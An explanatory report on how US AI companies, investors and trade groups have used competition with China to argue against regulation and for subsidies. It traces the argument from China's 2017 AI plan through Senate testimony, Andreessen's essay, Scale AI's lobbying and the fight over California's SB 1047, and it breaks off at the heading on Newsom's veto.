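# The "race with China" argument in AI industry lobbying

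## What the argument says and where it came from

The China argument is a case against regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. American AI companies, investors and trade groups have told lawmakers, in roughly these words, that China will build advanced AI regardless, so US rules that slow US firms only give China the lead. The argument is part of a wider race narrative, in which the two countries compete to reach advanced AI first. People have also used that narrative to ask for research money, military contracts and limits on what China may buy.

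Three terms from American policy recur in this report. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of firms build them, so in practice a rule about frontier models applies only to those firms. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. States have written AI rules while Congress has passed very little, so companies that dislike the state rules can ask Congress to preempt them. Export controls are US rules that restrict foreign sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. They are meant to slow Chinese developers, whereas the rules that the China argument opposes bind American ones.

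### The four steps

Few of the people who use the argument set out all of it. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does.
2. Whichever country leads in advanced AI gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. American rules slow American firms but not Chinese ones.
4. The speed that America loses costs it more than the rule protects.

If all four hold for a given rule, Washington should not adopt it.

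The argument depends on its first step, the inevitability claim, more than it seems to. Without that claim, an American rule might slow both countries, because Chinese developers might be following the American frontier at a distance and slow down when it does, or Beijing might agree to matching limits. If the claim is true, American restraint changes only who arrives first. The phrase "whatever the United States does" is too strong, since anyone who supports export controls believes that Washington can slow China by withholding chips. The argument needs only the narrower claim that no rule America puts on its own firms will change what China builds.

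Much of the support for the second step comes from security thinking. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications and major policy documents, and collected the reasons writers give for treating AI as a matter of national security: most AI advances have both civilian and military uses, software is harder to contain within borders than missiles are, and governments and defence contractors are already putting a lot of money into military AI. These reasons are reasonable and don't depend on lobbying. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, some Biden administration officials went further after the release of ChatGPT. They came to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever got there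 first would hold lasting dominance. Much depends on whether that dominance would last. If a lead of a few months brings only a few months of advantage, a rule that delays development by a few weeks does little harm.

The third step contains two factual claims, one about how much the rule slows American firms and one about what Chinese firms face instead. The fourth step is a comparison that has to be made separately for each rule. A law that requires a developer to publish a safety plan might take some weeks of staff time, while one that requires a government licence before release might delay a model by a year. Someone who cites China against both laws without estimating the delay each would cause or the harm each would prevent has not made this comparison.

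Someone can therefore believe in the race and still reject the conclusion about rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Transformer reported that he responded to this risk by calling for tighter export controls. Someone who believes in the race might even want certain domestic rules because of it. For example, a law requiring American labs to guard their models against theft would slow those labs a little, but it might do more to slow a Chinese competitor that had hoped to steal the models.

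### A Chinese target and an American sales pitch

The race narrative took hold in Washington in 2017 in response to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council released on 20 July. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to match the advanced level worldwide by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. By 2030, China's core AI industry was also to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, and related industries ten times that.

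The plan's text supports American readers who saw it as a declaration of rivalry. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets out to secure a first-mover advantage for China. Much of the rest fits the China argument less well. The plan concedes that China still trailed the developed countries, with no major original results in basic theory, core algorithms or high-end chips, and far too few top specialists. It gives population ageing, medical care and industrial upgrading as reasons for the plan. It also schedules regulation alongside growth, with ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, and the beginnings of a body of AI law and the capacity to assess and control the security of AI systems by 2025. The plan did more than any other document to start the American talk of a race, and it is good evidence that Beijing wanted to lead. It is poor evidence for the argument's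 third step, because it provides for rules on Chinese firms too, and its targets can't show whether Beijing would keep to them if America held back.

DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), a companion analysis by the translators, described a boom already under way, with AI conferences in the leading cities and start-ups filling investors' schedules. American defence circles reacted quickly. Transformer cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the technological contest with the space race and said it might matter more. By mid-2018, talk of an AI arms race was all over the American media, according to a *Wired* article that He and Heeks quote.

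Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, had reportedly begun using the theme in 2017, when OpenAI was a small research laboratory. The account comes from a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which they discussed with the law professor Kate Klonick in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). According to Landymore's retelling in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, Altman warned American intelligence officials more than once about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said that OpenAI would need government funding in the billions to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he answered, "I've heard things." An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

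This evidence is limited because it rests on one magazine's reporting and on the judgment of an official whom neither Landymore nor Transformer names. Landymore also writes that the official thought Altman had made it all up, which goes further than the quoted words. If the account is right, Altman wanted public funding and no rule was in question, so he was using only the first two of the argument's four steps.

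According to the same reporting, Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, also considered playing world powers off against one another that year, for instance through a bidding war for the company's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to fund the company because not funding it starts to look dangerous. People at OpenAI were discussing how to start a race they stood to gain from, rather than warning about an existing one. The company dropped the idea after some employees threatened to quit.

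### Facebook, antitrust and privacy

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, raised competition with China when discussing regulation in April 2018. He was testifying to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help and which would not, Zuckerberg offered three principles, according to the U.S. Senate transcript. The first two were that companies should explain simply what they do with data and that users should have complete control over what they share. The third was "enabling innovation". He said companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but American firms still had to be able to innovate in those areas, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

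Later writers have slightly oversimplified Zuckerberg's argument. He accepted a consent rule in the same sentence that mentioned China, and a few minutes later he told Senator Maria Cantwell that Facebook would adopt the consent requirements of European law around the world, whatever Congress did. He resisted a rule that went beyond consent, but gave no example of one and no estimate of what it would cost. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* noted that China already had three billion-dollar companies devoted to face recognition while America had none, and attributed this largely to backing from the Chinese state, which uses the technology for public surveillance. If that explanation is right, looser consent rules in America would have done little to close the gap.

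An Associated Press photographer captured Zuckerberg's prepared notes, which were blunter. If a senator asked about splitting up the company, he planned to answer that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Sheryl Sandberg, his chief operating officer, made a similar point in public in 2019, saying that people worried about the size of American technology firms, but nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones.

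*US-China AI Race* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, a research group and persistent critic of large technology companies, collects these and other cases. It found that industry and national security figures were already citing the race to oppose antitrust and data privacy regulation and to argue for more government support for large-scale AI. Its evidence on antitrust is the most detailed. In September 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national security risks of several antitrust bills in the House of Representatives. The paper objected, among other things, that a bill restricting mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals, which is almost word for word the third step of the China argument. Twelve former security officials then sent a similarly worded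 letter. *Politico* later found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by the big technology firms.

In 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, objected to a proposed federal data protection law. He argued that it could make American firms less competitive at a time when the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". The AI Now Institute replied that China had been writing its own data protection law and had acted against its own technology giants, Alibaba and Tencent, for anticompetitive conduct. This is a fair objection to the claim that Chinese firms face no rules, but it does not show that the Chinese rules cost firms as much as the American proposals would have. The institute also noted that Chinese statutes do not guarantee enforcement.

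President Biden's July 2021 executive order on competition accepted the premise of foreign rivalry but held that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition among firms large and small, "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization." A government could therefore worry about China and still hold that breaking up concentrated industries would make America stronger.

The institute called the industry's use of the argument cynical, but its evidence did not establish that. It showed who made the argument, against which bills, and in some cases with whose money, but not that the argument changed any votes. A former defence official with ties to industry may still believe what he signs, and some of the critics in the review by He and Heeks think part of the rhetoric is sincere.

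### Schmidt's commission and Andreessen's essay

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the race narrative official standing. Congress created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that without action the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade". *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, quotes this warning alongside the commissioners' complaints about the slow pace of government.

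The commissioners mostly wanted a more active state. According to Transformer, they called for more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Defense Department and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind that policy, had worked at the commission. The commission, led by a former head of Google, also told Congress that the concentration of the AI industry threatened American competitiveness. As the AI Now Institute noted, it argued that the cost of computing power and the pull of a few rich employers left start-ups with less and less room to grow. In the same year, the industry's lobby was telling Congress that antitrust law would help China.

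The commission's successor argued more clearly against rules. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its director, Ylli Bajraktari, set up the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue the work with private money. In a 2022 paper, the new group contrasted the United States with the European Union, which was then debating its AI law, and recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance". The AI Now Institute complained that the group never clearly defined them.

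Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, made the argument in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote it because he believed a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023). He spent much of the nearly 7,000-word essay arguing that fears of catastrophe are misplaced, but he also wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). The Chinese government, he said, sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and means to spread that model across the world.

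That sentence already implies the fourth step. If losing to China is the greatest risk, it outweighs by definition any harm that a safety rule might prevent, so nobody needs to weigh the particular rule. Andreessen's demands followed from it. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted large companies and start-ups to build AI as aggressively as they could without government interference, and he wanted no barriers to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify. He also attacked large AI companies that might use talk of danger to win a "government-protect cartel". He ended with a call for governments and companies to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance" and with the slogan "We win, they lose" (quoted in Guzman, 2023).

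A month later Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there were two conversations to be had in Washington, Fortune (2023) reported. In one, officials disliked the technology companies and wanted to damage them. Once China came up, officials wanted American AI companies to succeed and to beat the Chinese. "It's a completely different conversation," he said. This is an investor's impression of his own meetings, and he had an interest in being thought persuasive. But Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America who doubts that rivalry is the right way to see the matter, gave Transformer much the same account of Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

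## Altman's "Who will control the future of AI?" and Scale AI's "AI war" advertisement

Two AI executives used the *Washington Post* to appeal to the government about China. Sam Altman published an opinion article there on 25 July 2024, during the presidential campaign. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration. Both said America had to stay ahead, but they mostly asked for government help, and neither named a law that Congress should repeal or block.

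### Altman's two futures and four requests

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," he wrote. He called America's continued lead "far from guaranteed" because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up, and he cited the 2030 target from China's 2017 plan. He predicted that if these governments got ahead, they would force American companies to share user data and might build new cyberweapons.

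The choice leaves out some likely outcomes. The two countries might stay so close that neither can dictate to the other, or they might agree on limits for the most dangerous uses. Altman allowed for something like such an agreement when he wrote later in the piece that setting global norms "will require us to engage with China". He didn't explain how a lead in AI would give Beijing power over the user data of companies outside China.

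He then listed four things that government and industry had to get right:

- On security, he wanted AI companies to protect their training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy), with the government as a partner.
- On infrastructure, he wanted many more data centres and power plants, along with investment in training engineers and researchers.
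- Under the name "commercial diplomacy", he wanted Washington to clarify how it would apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and to say which chips, data and code could sit in data centres abroad.
- On global norms, he suggested several models for a new body, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names.

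| Request | Government money | Limits on rivals | Duties on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Some, as a partner | Yes, by making theft harder | None in law; companies would design the measures |
| Infrastructure | Yes, probably the most, but he named no sum | None directly | None |
| Commercial diplomacy | Little | Yes, through chip and investment rules | Some, on what it may keep abroad |
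| Global norms | Possibly, for a fund to help other countries buy computing power | Depends on what China accepts | Depends on the body's powers |

The last row is the most relevant to whether Altman was asking for regulation, because a body like the nuclear agency could inspect OpenAI's work, while one like ICANN would mostly coordinate. He said that finding the right body was important, but left the choice open. He was more insistent about infrastructure, telling Axios that state governments also had to do more to provide data centres, power, water and manufacturing.

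GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* quoted Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought Altman wanted to make AI a "national champion". Bade said every new technology industry tells Washington that it is essential to American power and should therefore get subsidies, a description that fits Altman's infrastructure request. GZERO Media also wrote that Altman urged additional export controls, but he had asked only for clarity about them, which could equally mean looser or tighter controls. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* observed that the friendly countries that would import American AI are also roughly OpenAI's market.

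The article barely uses competition with China as an argument against regulation. Altman credited America's lead to a political system that had "empowered" companies, entrepreneurs and academics to build, but he never said that American rules were slowing them down. GZERO Media read the article as hinting that the industry should regulate itself. The best evidence for that reading is that the article doesn't call for a licensing agency, which Altman had asked the Senate for a year earlier.

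### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

On 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing which rules they would write. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) contains Altman's full answer. He wanted a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and he wanted independent experts to audit the results. His written statement, which OpenAI published as *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), suggested licensing or registration for developing such models as well as for releasing them. IBM's witness at the hearing opposed a new agency, so Altman was then asking for more regulation than IBM was.

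At the same hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham said that the United States would never get regulation right without doing something about China. Altman replied that there had to be some set of controls "that do have global effect". In 2023, then, he treated Chinese research as a reason to extend the rules abroad, and he still wanted them at home.

Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman returned for a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. Fortune (2025) described his audience as largely friendly and deferential. The chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by contrasting America's light regulation of the early internet with Europe's heavier regulation. The official record, *Winning the AI Race* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), shows that Cruz asked each witness how close China was and how America could stay ahead. Altman said the American lead was "not a huge amount of time". To keep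 it, he wanted infrastructure, a spirit of innovation and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". When Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy handed prior approval" process like Europe's, Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

Requiring a company to obtain a licence before it releases a model is a form of prior approval, so the two positions are hard to reconcile. In Altman's defence, Cruz's question was loaded, and the licence Altman proposed in 2023 would have covered only the most capable models. He had wanted lighter treatment for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers. But he didn't defend even that narrow version to Cruz. His support for other forms of oversight had weakened too. In 2023 he wanted to require independent audits, but when Senator John Hickenlooper asked about voluntary outside evaluations in 2025, he praised them without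 proposing a requirement. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, needed to set AI standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful."

He told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, and he agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk.

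Altman's best evidence that approval rules do harm came from Europe. He said OpenAI often couldn't launch a new model or feature there at first because of the long process it had to go through, and that being "some number of months behind" was painful for users. Such rules can therefore delay access, but OpenAI went on building its models in America in the meantime, so the example doesn't show that they delay development. An American rule might do more damage, since it would apply in the company's home market, but Altman gave no estimate. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, gave figures for delays in building permits. He said a federal wetlands permit for a data centre often took 18 to 24 months, while state and local permits took six to nine. Congress could shorten the federal wait without changing any rule about AI models.

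Altman came closest to explaining his change of position in his answer to Schatz, when he said that "as I have learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He didn't say what he had learned, and an earlier answer makes this explanation harder to accept. In 2023 he had told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models did not need a licensing agency, but that one would be needed as developers approached AGI. In his written statement for the 2025 hearing, he said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term. By his earlier reasoning, the case for licensing had become stronger. He may have concluded that regulators would do the job badly, which would be a respectable reason, but he did not make that argument.

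Other explanations are political and financial. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a "notable shift in posture" for some industry leaders, Altman among them. Because several executives shifted at once, a change in Washington is a more likely cause than something one of them learned. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and the committee's chairman was hostile to European-style regulation. Altman also had more at stake. In January he had stood with the president to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres, which needed permits, electricity and chips. OpenAI's submission to the White House that spring had already tied its requests to China.

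The kind of self-interest Andreessen suspected might also explain Altman's 2023 position, since OpenAI could have afforded a licence more easily than a start-up. The exemptions Altman proposed for smaller developers count against this, though a threshold based on capability would still have applied to any start-up that caught up with OpenAI. The political explanation fits the timing best, but it doesn't prove that either position was insincere. Altman changed his position again in September 2026, when he supported slowing down.

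### Wang's "AI war"

In his advertisement, Wang told the new president that "America must win the AI war" and linked to a longer letter. His company, Scale AI, uses a large network of contractors to label and generate the data that developers use to train AI models. Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, put the company's value at $14 billion and noted that Wang and Altman were close friends who had been roommates during the pandemic.

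In the letter, which Scale AI published on its website, Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. He asked the administration to take five steps:

1. Move federal AI spending from algorithms towards computing power and data, and spend more than China on putting AI to use.
2. Create a task force to review all regulations that affect the future AI workforce.
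3. Make every federal agency "AI-ready" by 2027, which would mean getting government data into a form that AI systems can use.
4. Produce the cheapest energy in the world, beginning with a plan in the first 100 days.
5. Regulate AI by sector and by use, test frontier models for unforeseen risks, and have NIST develop the testing standards.

Some of these proposals closely match what Scale sells. Wang wrote that leading technology companies put about 60% of their AI investment into computing power, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, whereas the government put roughly 90% into algorithms. Copying the companies' split would give data 30% of federal AI investment, up from a share of the roughly 10% that data and computing power received together. Albergotti thought it a "huge mistake" to dismiss such proposals as self-interested hype, because underrating AI could have severe consequences.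 He is right that a supplier can give good advice about what it sells, but its commercial interest is still a reason to check its numbers.

The safety request leaves more room for regulation than the advertisement's slogan suggests. Wang wanted agencies to identify where existing rules covered AI and where they "may require new ones". He was blunter in his interview with Albergotti: "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal." Even so, he evidently thought that testing frontier models would do little harm to leadership, since he included testing in a plan for winning.

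### Scale's contracts and the spending figures

Scale was already a defence contractor when Wang wrote to Trump. In 2022 it received a $249 million Defense Department deal, according to Transformer. Wang had also told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, and that the country that brings new technology into warfare fastest wins. Scale and the software company Palantir both pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and the department's request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Military officials also wanted more AI for their own reasons. Mark Esper, then the defence secretary, had urged technology companies to work with the military as early as 2019.

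In the January 2025 letter, Wang gave a larger figure, writing that China's government outspent America's "by about 10 times on AI implementation and adoption". He gave no source and no total for either country. His earlier figure was about AI in general, and it is plausible only as a claim about government spending, because America is far ahead in private investment. Transformer notes that Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, while Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion from all its funding rounds and its stock market listing.

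The later figure covers only government spending on putting AI to use, and by Wang's own percentages, a gap of about ten to one could exist between two governments with almost equal AI budgets. If "implementation and adoption" means computing power and data, it received about a tenth of federal AI money by his account. If China's government had the same total budget but divided it the way American companies do, it would spend nine tenths on those two items, or nine times the American amount. Wang did write that America was spending less overall, but the tenfold figure doesn't establish that. At most, it supports his complaint about how Washington divided its money.

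Wang returned to Congress in April and told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that he had come to discuss how to "stay ahead of China" (Wang, 2025, *Statement by Alexandr Wang*). The Japan Times reported that he asked for a national AI data reserve and enough power for data centres, and he urged lawmakers to avoid an onerous patchwork of state rules. His January letter had used the race narrative to ask for money, energy and testing without mentioning the states, but by April he was also using it to argue against regulation.

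### What followed in Washington

Altman's request for infrastructure was followed by the most visible action. Stargate came six months after his article. It had the president's backing but was an investment project led by companies, not a federal building programme. OpenAI then offered to help other countries build data centres if they invested in Stargate, so it was conducting some commercial diplomacy itself.

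Washington clarified its export rules in a way the industry disliked. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which capped shipments of advanced chips to a large group of countries that included India, Poland and Switzerland. Smith told the Senate that the caps had sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't count on American supply. By the May hearing, Trump had confirmed that he would rescind the rule. Altman's call for engagement with China did not shape the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". According to the China specialist Samm Sacks, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that month said the line made things harder for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

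Several of Wang's requests also resemble later policy. By May 2025 the White House budget office had issued memos on how agencies should use and buy AI, and Trump had signed orders on AI education and on training for skilled trades. The Action Plan promised faster approval of AI infrastructure and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Defense Department. Wang may have had influence through Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior AI appointees and a former managing director at Scale. But the advertisement can't have prompted the revocation of Biden's order, because the revocation came a day earlier. Wang also told Albergotti that the incoming officials he had met over the inauguration weekend were all already excited about AI, so they may not have needed much persuading.

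Cruz agreed with him about the race but was less receptive to his request for NIST testing standards. At the May hearing, Cruz said that "standards" was often a "code word for regulations" and that European standards for the internet had killed the technology industry there.

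## California's AI safety bill SB 1047

In 2024 AI investors and companies cited competition with China to oppose a California bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047). Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill set out exact thresholds, duties and penalties, so readers can check the later steps of the China argument against its text.

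### Thresholds, duties and penalties

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. No publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations by July 2024, according to Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024).

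A developer above the threshold would have had duties at three stages:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, with trade secrets and other sensitive parts removed.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.
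- Afterwards, it had to hire an independent auditor every year, send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill also protected whistleblowers and made operators of large computing clusters check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

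The attorney general could have sued for damages, a court order or a civil penalty. The penalty would have been at most 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. It would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or put public safety at imminent risk. The bill would not have required developers to get a licence or other approval before releasing a model, so it was milder than the licensing agency Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

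### Where China came into the campaign

Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), led the opposition. Transformer reported that the firm paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their Assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In June, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that the bill amounted to "asymmetric warfare against ourselves" because adversary countries were not slowing down. He expected founders to move abroad rather than risk jail or ruin.

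Midha based this third step of the China argument on a false claim about the bill, that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for harm. Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that the bill had required only "reasonable assurance", which the text expressly distinguished from certainty. Legislators later lowered the standard to reasonable care.

In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with the best American models, which made it "the worst time" for new burdens. The firm then listed seven objections, none about China. It mentioned China again under the heading of California's economy, where it warned that developers might leave for other states and countries, "including China". Its examples, Apple, HP and Tesla, had moved or expanded to places like Texas and North Carolina.

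On 21 August OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. It mentioned China once, when Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that a clear federal framework would help America keep its advantage "against countries like China". He was arguing about which government should write the rules. OpenAI said it supported federal regulation, and it had endorsed a bill in Congress to strengthen the new US AI Safety Institute. But Congress had passed no binding rules for frontier models, so in the short run OpenAI's position meant having no such rules. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener said the company had not criticised "a single provision" of his bill. That is slightly unfair, since Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board.

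Meta seems to have relied on other arguments, although its chief executive had raised Chinese competition in the Senate in 2018. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes passages from the company's June letter, in which Meta complained that nobody had yet developed the required safety tests and that the bill put unrealistic duties on open-source developers. The quoted passages don't mention China.

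Several Democrats in Congress took the unusual step of opposing a state bill from their own party. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August with concerns about "U.S. competitiveness", but she did not name a competitor (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Twelve days later, at the end of a long letter about other problems, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that America's lead over China was "by no means guaranteed" and that the state should take great care not to damage innovation. In the next sentence they wrote that the federal government would have to negotiate international adherence to AI rules. If such a negotiation could succeed with China, the first step of the China argument would be wrong.

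### The other objections

Fortune (2024) listed the opponents' complaints in July and put China last, after vague wording, legal uncertainty, the power of large companies, and harm to start-ups and open-source developers. Most of these complaints did not depend on China having an AI industry.

| Objection | What opponents feared | What the final text provided |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Developers would answer for strangers' changes to models they had given away, and would need a "kill switch" for every copy | A shutdown duty only for copies the developer controlled, but a duty of care that extended to modified copies |
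| Start-ups | The thresholds would soon catch small firms that can't afford lawyers | Minimum costs of $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning |
| Criminal penalties | Officers would sign risk statements under penalty of perjury | A signed statement, with no mention of perjury |
| Federal jurisdiction | States lack the expertise to handle weapons and national security | A clause that gave way to any federal law preempting the act |
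| Immature science | Developers would have to meet standards that did not exist | A duty to consider federal and industry guidance, not to follow it |

The objection about start-ups was the weakest. Andreessen Horowitz noted that several companies it funded had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, but a company that can spend that much on a single model is no longer small for the bill's purposes. Critics had a stronger objection about open models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), organisations that build or share open AI software, supported the bill's goals but feared it would harm open-source developers. The amendments did not fully address this concern, because a developer that publishes its model's weights can't control what others do with the copies.

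The most specific version of the China argument against SB 1047 concerned open models. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The argument was that American firms would stop giving their models away for fear of liability, and developers everywhere would build on Chinese models instead. Companies sometimes hold models back because of regulation, and Representative Zoe Lofgren cited as an example Meta's decision in the summer of 2024 not to release an advanced model in Europe.

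Stoica's one-year forecast was still hard to justify. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1-405B, was below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the bill would have affected only its successors. By one popular ranking, three of the six best open models were already Chinese. Chinese developers might well have taken the lead in open models even without the bill.

### Who would have had to comply, and at what cost

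Wiener replied to the threat of an exodus that moving would not exempt developers from the bill. He wrote that it applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, just as the state's privacy law did. Technology companies had also predicted an exodus before that law passed in 2018, but it didn't happen.

The bill's text was less clear than Wiener suggested about which developers it covered. It defined developers by the training they carried out, without requiring them to be located or do business in California. Andreessen Horowitz called this a constitutional flaw. The firm also argued that state law normally applies only within the state, so developers could avoid the bill by leaving. A court would probably have had to decide how far beyond California the bill applied.

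If Wiener was right, a Chinese company offering a covered model in California would have had the same duties as OpenAI. That weakens but doesn't refute the claim that the bill would have slowed only American firms. California would have struggled to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or assets there. A Chinese developer could also have given up the Californian market and kept building for customers at home, which OpenAI could hardly do.

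Supporters compared the cost of the bill's duties with what the covered companies already spent. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, asked how a start-up could afford to train one of the most expensive models ever built but not to test it and report the results. A compliance programme that cost $5 million would add 5% to the cost of the cheapest covered training run, and a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive one.

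The China argument depends more on delay than on expense. The bill set no waiting period, and the large labs had already promised the White House that they would test their models for safety. Most of the delay would have come from testing they said they would do anyway. The main exception was that a developer would have had to fix a model that failed its tests or keep it off the market. A cautious company might also have delayed a safe model because it was unsure what a court would consider an unreasonable risk. Nobody in the campaign seems to have estimated how many weeks that would have added.

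Some of the bill's requirements might have slowed China. Developers had to protect their models from "advanced persistent threats", the security term for well-funded, patient attackers who often work for governments. The identity checks at computing clusters would also have made it harder for a Chinese laboratory to rent American chips under a false name. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) called those checks "industry-killing". The trade groups SIIA and CTA (2024) told Newsom that the bill would weaken national security, but its supporters included Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

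Anthropic's view matters more than most, because it would have had to comply and because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the race with China seriously. At first it offered to support the bill only with large changes. It wanted to drop a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and to hold developers liable after a catastrophe instead of enforcing precautions beforehand. Legislators removed the agency and limited the civil penalties, although the attorney general could still have asked a court to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said it believed the bill was good on balance, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by supporters of the bill. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* said many people took Anthropic's letter as a tacit endorsement. Elon Musk, founder of the competing lab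 xAI, also praised the bill. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, because a large lab can bear compliance costs more easily than a new competitor, but it had a strong interest in noticing if the bill would make America lose its lead.

### Newsom's veto

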